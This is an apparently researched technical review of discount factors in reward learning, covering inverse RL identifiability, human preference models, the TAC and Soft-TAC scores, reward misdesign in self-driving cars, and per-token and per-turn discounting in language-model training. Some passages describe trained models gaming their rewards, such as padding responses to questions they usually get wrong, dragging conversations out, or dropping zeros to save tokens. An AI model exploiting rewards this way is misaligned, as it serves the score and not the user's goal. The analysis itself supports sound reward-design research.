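Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that they order policies identically and 1 means that they order them in opposite ways. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. This holds for every model of behavior that shaping doesn't affect and every environment in which actions affect what happens next. Large shaping terms can make two rewards that behavior can't distinguish almost opposite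 at the wrong discount, and no single learned reward can be close to both. Misjudging how random a person's choices are doesn't cause this problem.

This is a worst-case result, and the bad cases become more extreme as the error in γ shrinks. In the example, reversing the ranking with an assumed discount of 0.989 would take shaping about ten times as large as with 0.98. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the learner to plausible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is among them.

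The theorem also compares the learned and true rewards under one shared discount. A designer is better off keeping the learned reward together with the discount assumed in learning it. If the person's choices are partly random in the way the model assumes, each mistake loses the same amount of value under the learned pair as under the person's own pair. Only the weights on early and late mistakes differ, as they did when a new reward kept the same policies optimal under another discount. Using 0.98 instead of 0.99 changes few rankings in a short task. The danger is that someone later corrects the discount but keeps the old reward, or uses the reward in an environment with different transition probabilities.

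### Watching people who don't discount exponentially

Inference is harder still if the person discounts hyperbolically, because the analyst also has to know how that person deals with their own changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on successive steps. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

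A person who sticks to the original plan buys the gym membership and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee changing their mind buys it but doesn't exercise, and someone who does foresee it doesn't buy the membership. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the second person values owning a membership for its own sake.

The problem remains even with the right model of the person and unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all episodic environments, for any reward the person might have, another reward produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. Their result excludes only the case where γ equals the person's relative weight on the next step, which is 1/2 in the gym example, and even then the problem occurs in some environments. A designer who plans to train an ordinary discounted agent therefore can't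 rely on this behavior to determine what the agent should do.

Learning the person's decision rule from the same data doesn't remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that some degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and decision rule. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

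These theorems all concern behavior, but comparisons of clips can contain more information. On the workshop route, a clip that stops inside the workshop has a return of 0 under one reward and −99 under the other. People who judge clips by the sum of rewards would judge this one very differently under the two rewards, so their answers would distinguish rewards that can't be told apart from behavior. Their answers would not do this if every clip ran from the same start to the end of the episode, because shaping would then add the same amount to each return. Nor would they if people judged how good the actions were instead of adding up rewards.

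### Beliefs that look like a discount

People often seem to judge more than the rewards they see. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips. In one, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

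Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how much a clip's actions lower the expected return from the best available. They tested this on a grid where a delivery vehicle earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding participants who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did.

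In theory, unlimited comparisons based on regret also determine which policies are optimal, even if γ is unknown, but they don't necessarily determine γ itself. With one-step clips, a suitable reward at any other discount below 1 gives each action the same regret as the original reward and discount do, for the same reason that Cao and colleagues' formula works at every γ.

The regret model assumes that the viewer knows how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person judges a clip by adding its rewards to the value they expect from its final state onward, and that expectation may be wrong. For example, a chess player may prefer a clip in which the agent captures a queen because they expect the capture to lead to a win. The learner fits the reward and these expected values as two separate functions.

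Expectations of this kind can produce a preference for early rewards in a person who doesn't discount at all. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel every 100 steps and each delivery has a reward of 1. One clip shows a delivery followed by 20 steps of progress toward the next one, and another clip of the same length ends with a delivery. Both contain one delivery, but a viewer who expects the work to continue would value the 20 steps of progress in the first clip at about 20/100 = 0.2 of a delivery. A learner that ignores expectations would fit the same preference by setting 1 − γ^20 to 0.2, which gives γ = 0.989. Conversely, a person who does discount may seem not to if they expect trouble after the early delivery.

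Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on simulated choices in a grid of 25 cells. Two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from both, using about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips for each. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the expected future is then the same and cancels out.

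The same precaution helps when measuring γ. In the parcel comparisons, the robot should finish both clips in the same place, with the same work left. Marklund and Van Roy don't estimate a discount. They rank endless trajectories in the limit as γ approaches 1, and their model of how people judge clips has no discount inside the clip.

### Teaching people to judge by the model's rule

A designer could also choose the rule first and teach people to follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this without changing what people wanted from the task. They showed people each clip's sum of rewards or its regret while they compared clips, trained people to judge by one of those measures, or changed only the wording of the question.

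Showing people the numbers brought their choices close to the intended rule, and so did training them. Showing the numbers isn't practical in real use, since the designer would already need to know the reward function. Changing the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings. In a follow-up experiment, people who learned a rule on one task didn't follow it on a new one, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

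The tasks had no discount, so the experiments don't show whether people can learn to apply a particular γ. The easiest rule to teach is probably to ignore when things happen in a clip, which amounts to γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, an event 70 steps into a clip should count about half as much as one at the start, and few people could judge that by eye.

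## How can a reward-discount pair be tested against human rankings?

A designer can find some faults in a reward-discount pair by comparing just two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) used such comparisons in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* to review reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They studied ten papers closely, nine of which gave enough information to estimate returns.

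### Checking one comparison at a time

The first comparison is between a drive that crashes halfway and staying parked. As mentioned earlier, seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash higher. One of them, published with the driving simulator CARLA, did so because its penalties were tiny. On a 1 km route, it gives the crashing car 500 for the distance covered and 3 for its speed, then subtracts 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The return is about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

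Knox and colleagues added up these rewards without a discount because they regarded discounting as an aid to training, not as part of an episodic goal, though nearly all the papers they reviewed had used it. Discounting doesn't change the ranking under the CARLA reward. The crashing car's running total never falls below the parked car's, so the crash ranks higher at every γ above 0.

The two reward functions that passed this comparison faced a harder one, which tests how much risk they tolerate. If p is the chance of a successful drive, driving and staying parked tie when

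G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two reward functions was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a crash and 1 for reaching the other side. Without discounting, waiting out the 20-second time limit has a return of −1, a four-second crossing has a return of 0.8, and a crash halfway through that crossing has a return of −10.1. Trying to cross therefore has a higher expected return than waiting if the probability of crossing safely is above 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means a crash risk below 16.5%.

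This tie point depends on the discount, even though the order of the three certain outcomes does not. Applying a discount to the same rewards gives:

| γ | Crash risk at which crossing and waiting tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 0.99 | 12.9% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% |

Here a lower discount factor makes the ranking more cautious. The penalty for waiting builds up over 20 seconds, so discounting shrinks it more than it shrinks the penalty for a crash two seconds away. When the crash comes late, a lower discount factor can make the ranking less cautious. In the earlier example of a car that earns +1 on each of 50 steps before crashing, driving ranks above parking once γ falls below about 0.976, even if the crash is guaranteed.

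The other reward function that passed has a tie point of 3.8%. The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which would put the tie point at 18%, but the formula beside that number gives about −2,342, which puts it at 3.8%. Each drive in that task covers about 40 meters, so a 3.8% crash risk means roughly one crash per kilometer. By the reviewers' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

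With a realistic crash penalty, an untrained policy could learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding a temporary shaping term that softens the penalty early in training. Either way, the reward function that defines the goal can keep its full penalty throughout.

Outsiders can rarely run these checks with a discount because papers omit the necessary details. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, and the reviewers had to request the missing details for the other nine. In one project, the car received rewards every 100 milliseconds but the discount applied every 400, so a reader who knew only γ would have misjudged the horizon by a factor of four.

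### Scoring a whole ranking

A failed comparison proves that a pair has a fault, but not how much of the ranking is wrong. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the agreement over many comparisons. A person ranks some trajectories or lotteries, the designer ranks the same ones by expected return, and the score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X0)(P + Q + Y0))

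P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X0 is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y0 is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is tau-b, the version of Kendall's rank correlation that adjusts for ties, so 1 again means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

The four outcomes in the earlier driving example (the safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the 10% gamble) form six pairs. The ranking by return differs from the person's ranking only in whether the gamble is above parking, so P = 5, Q = 1 and the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, a score of s means the two rankings match on a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the pairs, which is about 83% here.

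The person doesn't have to compare every pair, but their answers must not form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The score weights every pair equally, so misordering two nearly identical trips lowers it as much as ranking a dangerous gamble above staying parked. A designer should therefore look at the list of disagreements as well as the score.

### Varying the discount

The score can change when only γ does. In the following invented example, a robot has four steps, and its reward function gives these rewards:

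- A: 0, 0, 0, 10 (it finishes a large job at the end)
- B: 4, 0, 0, 0 (it does a small job at once)
- C: 0, 0, 0, 0 (it does nothing)
- D: 6, 0, 0, −8 (it rushes a job and later breaks something)

A person ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. With the rewards fixed, the returns are:

| γ | A | B | C | D | Order by return | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −2 | A, B, C, D | 1 |
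| 0.9 | 7.29 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | A, B, D, C | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 3.43 | 4 | 0 | 3.26 | B, A, D, C | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 5 | D, B, A, C | −0.33 |

A designer who saw only the last row might discard a good reward function. The result is even worse at γ = 0, where A and C tie at 0 and four of the other five pairs are in the wrong order, which gives (1 − 4)/√(6 × 5), or −0.55.

Between these rows, the score changes only at values of γ where two returns cross. It is 1 for every γ above 0.909, so these four trajectories can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.99 or 1. Comparisons with longer delays can narrow the range further. For example, a job worth 9 on the first step and one worth 10 on the hundredth have equal returns at γ ≈ 0.9989, so if the person prefers the later job, that rules out 0.99 and 0.998 for this reward function.

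The same ranking can also fit a different reward at a different discount. If the penalty for breakage is 9 instead of 8, the score is also 1 at γ = 0.9. A new trajectory, E, can separate the two candidates. It earns 6 immediately and breaks something on the tenth step. With a penalty of 8 and γ = 1, E has a return of −2 and ranks below doing nothing (C). With a penalty of 9 and γ = 0.9, E has a return of about 2.5 and ranks above C. The person's choice between E and C shows which candidate to drop.

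To test reward-discount pairs, the designer first collects human rankings of recorded trajectories that share a start state, keeping the details of every step so that any candidate reward function can score them. The designer then computes TAC for each candidate reward over a range of discounts, which requires no training. If several pairs score about equally well, the designer looks for trajectories that they order differently, usually ones with the same events at different times, and asks the person to rank those. When many candidates are tested, some will fit a short list of rankings by luck, so the designer should also check the chosen pair against rankings that weren't used to select it.

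Muslimani and colleagues point out that the formula can also compare two reward functions. An engineer who states a goal at γ = 1 but has to train at 0.99 can likewise use it to compare the rankings the two discounts produce, without collecting human rankings, and see how much of the intended order the lower discount preserves.

### Changes to the reward that don't affect the score

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for endless trajectories, TAC does not change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. They prove the same for potential-based shaping, provided both options in each pair share a start distribution. This matters because two designers may write the same goal on different scales or with different shaping terms, and their versions should get the same score.

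The result we proved holds only approximately for real recordings, because they end. After T steps, shaping with the right discount leaves an extra γ^T Φ(last state) in the return. In a 200-step recording at γ = 0.99, that is 13% of the last state's Φ, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. A designer who varies γ should leave out shaping terms, as explained earlier.

### Do practitioners choose better rewards with the score?

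In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one in each pair better fitted a ranking of 12 trajectories that was said to come from an expert. The reward functions were for Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid where an agent looks for food and water. Participants chose with the reward functions alone, with the TAC scores added, and with both the scores and a chart of the two rankings.

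A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better at the task than agents trained on the other one. The success rate was 0.65 when participants had only the reward functions, 0.93 when they also had the scores, and 0.95 when they had the chart as well. Without the scores, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Participants also found the choice less demanding with the scores, rating their workload at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7.

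Choosing between the two reward functions in each pair was easier than most design decisions. In 11 of the 12 pairs the researchers listed, agents trained on the worse reward function averaged fewer than two well-fed steps out of 200, while agents trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52. The results therefore show that TAC helps people spot a reward function that fails badly, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people choose between two reasonable ones.

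The researchers did not use a human expert's ranking. They ranked the trajectories by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. This gives early and late meals the same weight, so the ranking can't show how a human expert would weigh time. They also judged which reward function was better using only agents trained at γ = 0.99. In experiments by Booth and colleagues on the same task, success at one discount barely predicted success at another.

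The researchers also tested how many trajectories are needed by using TAC to rank 54 reward functions with 1,200 trajectories and again with smaller samples. The average rank correlation with the full-set ranking was 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.93 for 25. With 12, about 91% of the pairs of reward functions were in the same order as with the full set. The researchers deliberately included a mix of poor, middling and good behavior from half-trained agents in the samples. A sample of similar trajectories could contain no example of a serious fault, such as a late crash.

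### Tuning a lunar lander

In the 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues gave practitioners the more realistic task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the TAC score after every change.

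The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and ran 125 test landings. The average share of landings on the pad was 0.63 in the group with TAC and 0.20 in the group without it (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The results of individual participants were less even than these averages suggest:

| Group | Share of successful landings for each participant |
|---|---|
| With TAC | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.60, 0.17, 0 |
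| Without TAC | 0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Nearly all of the 0.20 comes from one person, and the groups are so small that one more success or failure would change the comparison substantially. The pattern still favors TAC, since four of the six participants who had it produced a reward function that landed the craft most of the time. Even with TAC, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

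A higher score also didn't guarantee a better lander. The simulator's reward function scored 0.62, and agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. Agents trained on one participant's weights, which scored 0.68, never landed. This may be partly because the 148 judgments included comparisons between failures, where the judge preferred a quick crash to one after a long, fuel-burning hover. A reward function can get many of these comparisons wrong and still rank good landings highest. It can also rank most clips correctly but be hard for an agent to learn from.

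The study leaves open whether TAC helps anyone to choose a discount, because γ was 0.99 throughout the Lunar Lander experiments.

### Training a reward to raise the score

Since tuning by hand took so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program adjust the reward to raise the score. TAC is awkward to optimize directly, because it moves in jumps and a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, averages the following quantity over all the pairs of trajectories:

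y × tanh(α[G(τ1) − G(τ2)])

Here y is 1 if the person prefers τ1 and −1 if they prefer τ2, and α controls how sharply the score responds to a difference in return. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order. If no returns tie, the average therefore approaches TAC.

The usual training method, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, corrects large errors more strongly than Soft-TAC does. If the clip that the person rejected has a return 3 higher than the one they chose, the usual method pushes to correct the error with a strength of 0.95 per unit of return. Soft-TAC with α = 1 pushes with a strength of only 0.01, so the pair has little effect on training. This helps if the person pressed the wrong key, but it is a drawback if the answer was right and the reward function is badly wrong, which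 may be exactly the case the designer cares about.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change which reward function is best, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the right answers. Their experiments used α = 1, where this guarantee may not hold.

In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with rewards learned through Soft-TAC and 50% of the time with rewards learned by the usual method, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Two simulated robot tasks gave similarly inconclusive results. In all three tasks, agents did much better with the simulator's own reward function than with rewards learned by either method.

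The clearest differences came from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers ranked recorded laps by lap time and learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. They then trained an agent to drive all 552 cars in the game:

| Reward function | Weight on progress | Average lap time | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.7 s | 0.97 |
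| Usual method | about 0.5 | 277.7 s | 0.965 |

The default reward function, with a weight of 1, gave a time of 276.0 seconds. The two learned reward functions have almost the same score, but one produced laps seven seconds faster than the other. Two reward functions can order the recorded laps almost identically but weight progress differently relative to the other rewards, and this difference affects what an agent learns.

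For racing against opponents, experts ranked videos from most aggressive to most timid, and the program learned one weight for overtaking and one for collisions. Agents trained on the aggressive version of the Soft-TAC reward averaged about 24 collisions per race, compared with 1 for the timid version. But the timid reward functions had a TAC of about −0.27, so they put only about 37% of the pairs in the experts' order, probably because the other weights were fixed. The agents still drove timidly, so a poor score doesn't always mean training will produce the wrong behavior.

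The researchers also recomputed scores from shorter stretches of these races, which last between 2,040 and 12,407 steps. Stretches of 500 steps gave nearly the same scores as whole races, which they took as a sign that TAC is robust. The discount could also explain this result. The agents trained at γ = 0.9896, which reduces a reward 500 steps away to about 0.5% of its weight. If the scores used the same discount, rewards after the first 500 steps could not have affected them much. In the longest race, those later steps make up 96% of what the experts watched.

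Soft-TAC depends on discounted returns, so a program could in principle adjust γ along with the reward weights. These experiments kept γ fixed. Adjusting it would give a meaningful result only if the compared trajectories differed enough in timing.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Other measures compare two reward functions instead of comparing one with a person's ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why watching a trained agent isn't enough to check a learned reward function. Suppose a person ranks three places A, B, C, and the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the person ranked last.

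Their measure, EPIC, first removes the effect of shaping from both reward functions. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If someone has added a shaping term to R, these extra terms cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a broad set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for reward functions that differ only by scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

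Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits the return an agent can lose by optimizing one instead of the other. This holds even if the transition probabilities change, provided the set of steps covers those the agents later take. TAC has no such guarantee. But the limit on lost return is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the same distance allows ten times as much loss at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99.

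EPIC can't test a discount because it applies the same γ to both reward functions, and the distance between a reward function and itself is 0 at every γ. In the four-trajectory example, TAC falls from 1 to −0.33 when γ drops from 1 to 0.5, but EPIC would give a distance of 0 because the reward function is unchanged.

STARC, a more recent family of distance measures, also compares reward functions under one given discount. Muslimani and colleagues also object that both EPIC and STARC need a true reward function to compare against. Outside benchmarks, a designer who had one would seldom need the test. Gleave and colleagues suggest that EPIC can still help by grouping reward functions learned in different ways, since a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right.

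### Ranking imagined trajectories

All the tests with TAC so far need recorded trajectories, including bad ones, and recording bad behavior can be dangerous or expensive. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* by collecting preferences about hypothetical trajectories. Two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, produce a short list of things to measure. For pandemic rules, these might include the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then makes up sets of totals for these measures, collects preferences between pairs of sets, and uses those preferences to fit a weight for each measure.

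The researchers tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway traffic. They used TAC to compare each learned reward function with a known one over 500 trajectories. In one insulin task, a language model answered the questions from a written description of the goal, and the resulting reward function scored 0.85 on average. Asking a language model to write a reward function directly from the same description gave 0.27. The new method usually did better, though not in every traffic task. No people answered the questions, so it is unclear whether people could judge such invented totals sensibly.

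The method can't show how a person weighs time, because the totals don't include when things happened. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set γ to 1, so 100 critical cases in the first week count the same as 100 in the last. Their formulas also allow a lower γ, but the designer would have to fix it before asking the first question, and the person would have to compare discounted sums, such as a discounted number of critical cases.

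## What does discounting do when language models are trained?

A discount applies once per step, so its effect on a language model depends on what counts as a step. A step can be a single token (a word or part of a word), a whole reply, or, in a longer task, a turn in which the model sends a command or message and the environment responds. Suppose a task takes 10 turns of 500 tokens each, with a reward of 1 for success at the end. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.91 at the first turn if each turn is a step, but practically nothing at the first token if each token is a step. To match a discount of 0.99 per turn, the discount per token would have to be about 0.99998.

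*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) compares choices of what counts as a step when language models learn in simulated environments. If each token is a step, episodes are thousands of steps long, and successful projects usually give a single reward at the end and set γ to 1. If each reply is a step, answering one question takes one step, so γ has no effect. Some developers treat a whole interaction of many turns as one step. This fixes γ at 1, because success earns the same score however many turns it takes.

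### Chatbots trained on single replies

Developers often collect human comparisons of single replies, fit a reward model to them and then train a chatbot to write replies that score highly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that this method ignores everything after the reply. In a conversation with several turns, that amounts to setting γ to 0 between replies. They list ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the models trained this way, and say that nobody has explained the choice.

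Suppose a user makes a vague request. If the chatbot guesses what the user means, its reply gets a reward of 3, and its next reply, which corrects the guess, gets 1. If it asks a question first, the question gets 1 and the next reply gets 6. Without discounting, asking has a return of 7 and guessing has a return of 4. At γ = 0, guessing ranks higher, by 3 to 1. Asking ranks higher only when γ exceeds 0.4.

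Knox and colleagues suggest another reading of the learned scores, based on the regret model described earlier. If people judge a reply by how far its expected return falls below that of the best available reply, the reward model learns each reply's advantage, which is 0 for the best reply and negative for any other. In the example, asking has an advantage of 0 and guessing has an advantage of −3. The chatbot should then choose to ask for any value of γ, because always choosing the best reply gives a total of 0, the highest possible. Setting γ to 0 is harmless here because the human judges have already taken the later turns into account.

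It is less certain whether human judges do so. The evidence for the regret model came from a delivery game whose rules the participants knew, whereas someone judging a single chatbot reply has to guess how the conversation would continue. If judges consider only how good the reply looks by itself, γ = 0 gives the wrong ranking in the example above.

Even when the advantages are exact, discounting them can rank whole conversations wrongly, though it doesn't change which reply is best. Suppose one conversation starts with a perfect reply, which has an advantage of 0, followed by a mistake with an advantage of −5. Another starts with a mistake with an advantage of −1 and has no others. The undiscounted totals are −5 and −1, but at γ = 0 they are 0 and −1, so the worse conversation ranks higher. The order is right only when γ is above 0.2. A developer who wants to compare whole conversations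 by these scores should therefore add the advantages without a discount.

Adding up learned scores can reward a chatbot for dragging a conversation out. Comparisons of single replies determine only the differences between scores, so a reward model that adds 0.5 to every score fits the data equally well. The extra 0.5 does no harm at γ = 0, but at γ = 1 it adds another 0.5 to the return with each further exchange.

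Knox and colleagues tested this problem in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that added up the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the task should end and whether going in a circle gave a positive total. The problem shrank when the training comparisons included steps after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, because these steps give the learned advantages a fixed reference point.

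### Discounting each token

For math and programming questions, a program can often check the final answer, so the model can write out its reasoning and receive one reward at the end. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. With that setting, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected return is the probability of being right.

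A lower γ makes the return depend on length. If γ is 0.999 per token, a final score keeps 90% of its value after 100 tokens and 37% after 1,000:

| Length of response | Right answer, scored 1 | Wrong answer, scored −1 | Wrong answer, scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |

If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1, discounting ranks short right answers above long ones, but long wrong answers above short ones. If the model has the same probability p of being right at any length, its expected return for a response of L tokens is (2p − 1)γ^L. Longer responses therefore have a higher expected return on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and a lower one on questions that it usually gets right, so training on these scores could teach the model to pad its responses to questions it usually gets wrong.

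Scoring wrong answers as 0 removes the reward for rambling, but the discount can still favor a short, careless response. Suppose a 100-token response is right half the time and a 1,000-token response is right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.999, their expected returns are 0.45 and 0.33, so the less accurate response ranks higher. The longer response ranks higher once γ exceeds about 0.99935.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this effect to shorten responses. They prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0 and finitely many policies to choose from, every γ close enough to 1 selects a policy with the highest possible accuracy and, among those, the shortest successful responses. When γ is close to 1, the expected return is roughly

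p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of success and L is now the average length of a successful response. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks until it only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. How close γ must be depends on the questions and the model.

The researchers therefore looked for the lowest γ that kept accuracy on the training questions at least as high as without a discount. They then compared the results on separate test questions:

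| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school math | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, school math | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition math | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 33% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy. The method depends on finding a suitable γ, though. In a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened responses but could make them less accurate.

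They also discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only the tokens used in reasoning. When they counted every token, accuracy on school math fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a small penalty per token has the same effect as discounting. However, the penalty also lowers the reward for long wrong answers, which a discount leaves at 0.

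Different rewards for the same response may need different discounts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments with a repetition penalty and a correctness reward, each with its own γ. A low γ worked better for the penalty, which then fell mainly on the repeated tokens. A high γ worked better for the correctness reward, and lowering it made the model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. When the rewards have different discounts, no single γ describes what the model is optimizing.

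Training can affect response length even when γ is 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such effect to λ, a PPO setting that weakens the training signal from the final score for tokens further from the end. PPO then averages the signal over all the tokens. If the critic's predictions barely change during the response, then at the common value of λ = 0.95, a score of −1 gives an average signal of about −0.2 per token in a 100-token response but only about −0.02 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, much as it would with a discount.

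To test this, the researchers trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, so every response scored −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the training loss fell. This is one way a training algorithm can be biased toward certain response lengths even when the problem itself has a discount factor of 1.

Setting λ to 1 as well should remove this effect, but Fatemi and colleagues warn that it makes training more sensitive to the critic's errors, especially in long responses. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found training stable with both settings at 1, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy and response length rose steadily, and the researchers say the two settings played a critical role. They scored wrong answers 0 rather than negatively, which may partly explain why their results differed.

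### Discounting each turn

When a model works over many turns, discounting each turn can reward it for finding a quicker method. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Halving the range each time finds the number in at most six guesses. With lower discount factors, the model used fewer guesses, approaching the number that halving requires.

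In other tasks, using fewer turns can mean leaving out necessary work. *ProCredit* tests this in AppWorld, a simulation in which a model uses phone and web apps to carry out requests such as changing several alarms. After each turn, a program checks how many of the requirements the model has met and rewards any progress. The model also gets 1 for completing the whole task. The researchers compared γ = 0.95 and γ = 1 per turn for their method and for an earlier one, GiGPO, whose default is 0.95. The table gives the share of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

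| Model size (parameters) | New method, γ = 0.95 | New method, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

The differences for the smallest model could be due to chance, but those for the larger models are hard to attribute to chance. The researchers attribute them to a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, final success is worth 0.63 at the first turn of a 10-turn attempt but only 0.23 at the first turn of a 30-turn attempt. When all the attempts at a task succeed, the shortest almost always gets the most credit. With their method, the two smaller models learned to finish in 9% and 20% fewer turns than models trained with a standard undiscounted method. Most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard tasks, where the models had needed those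 turns.

In the number game, guessing correctly in fewer turns is better, so a per-turn discount suits it. In the app tasks, someone who wants their alarms changed probably cares much more about getting the right alarms than about saving a few turns. For that person, γ = 0.95 is the wrong discount for defining the objective, and these results suggest that it is also a poor choice for the training algorithm.

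*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, and uses a discount per turn to assign credit. The model revises each program several times. A program that gives wrong results scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version. Each turn's reward is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. If three successive versions score 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the faulty first version gets a reward of 0 at γ = 0, 0.56 at γ = 0.4 and 1.6 at γ = 0.8.

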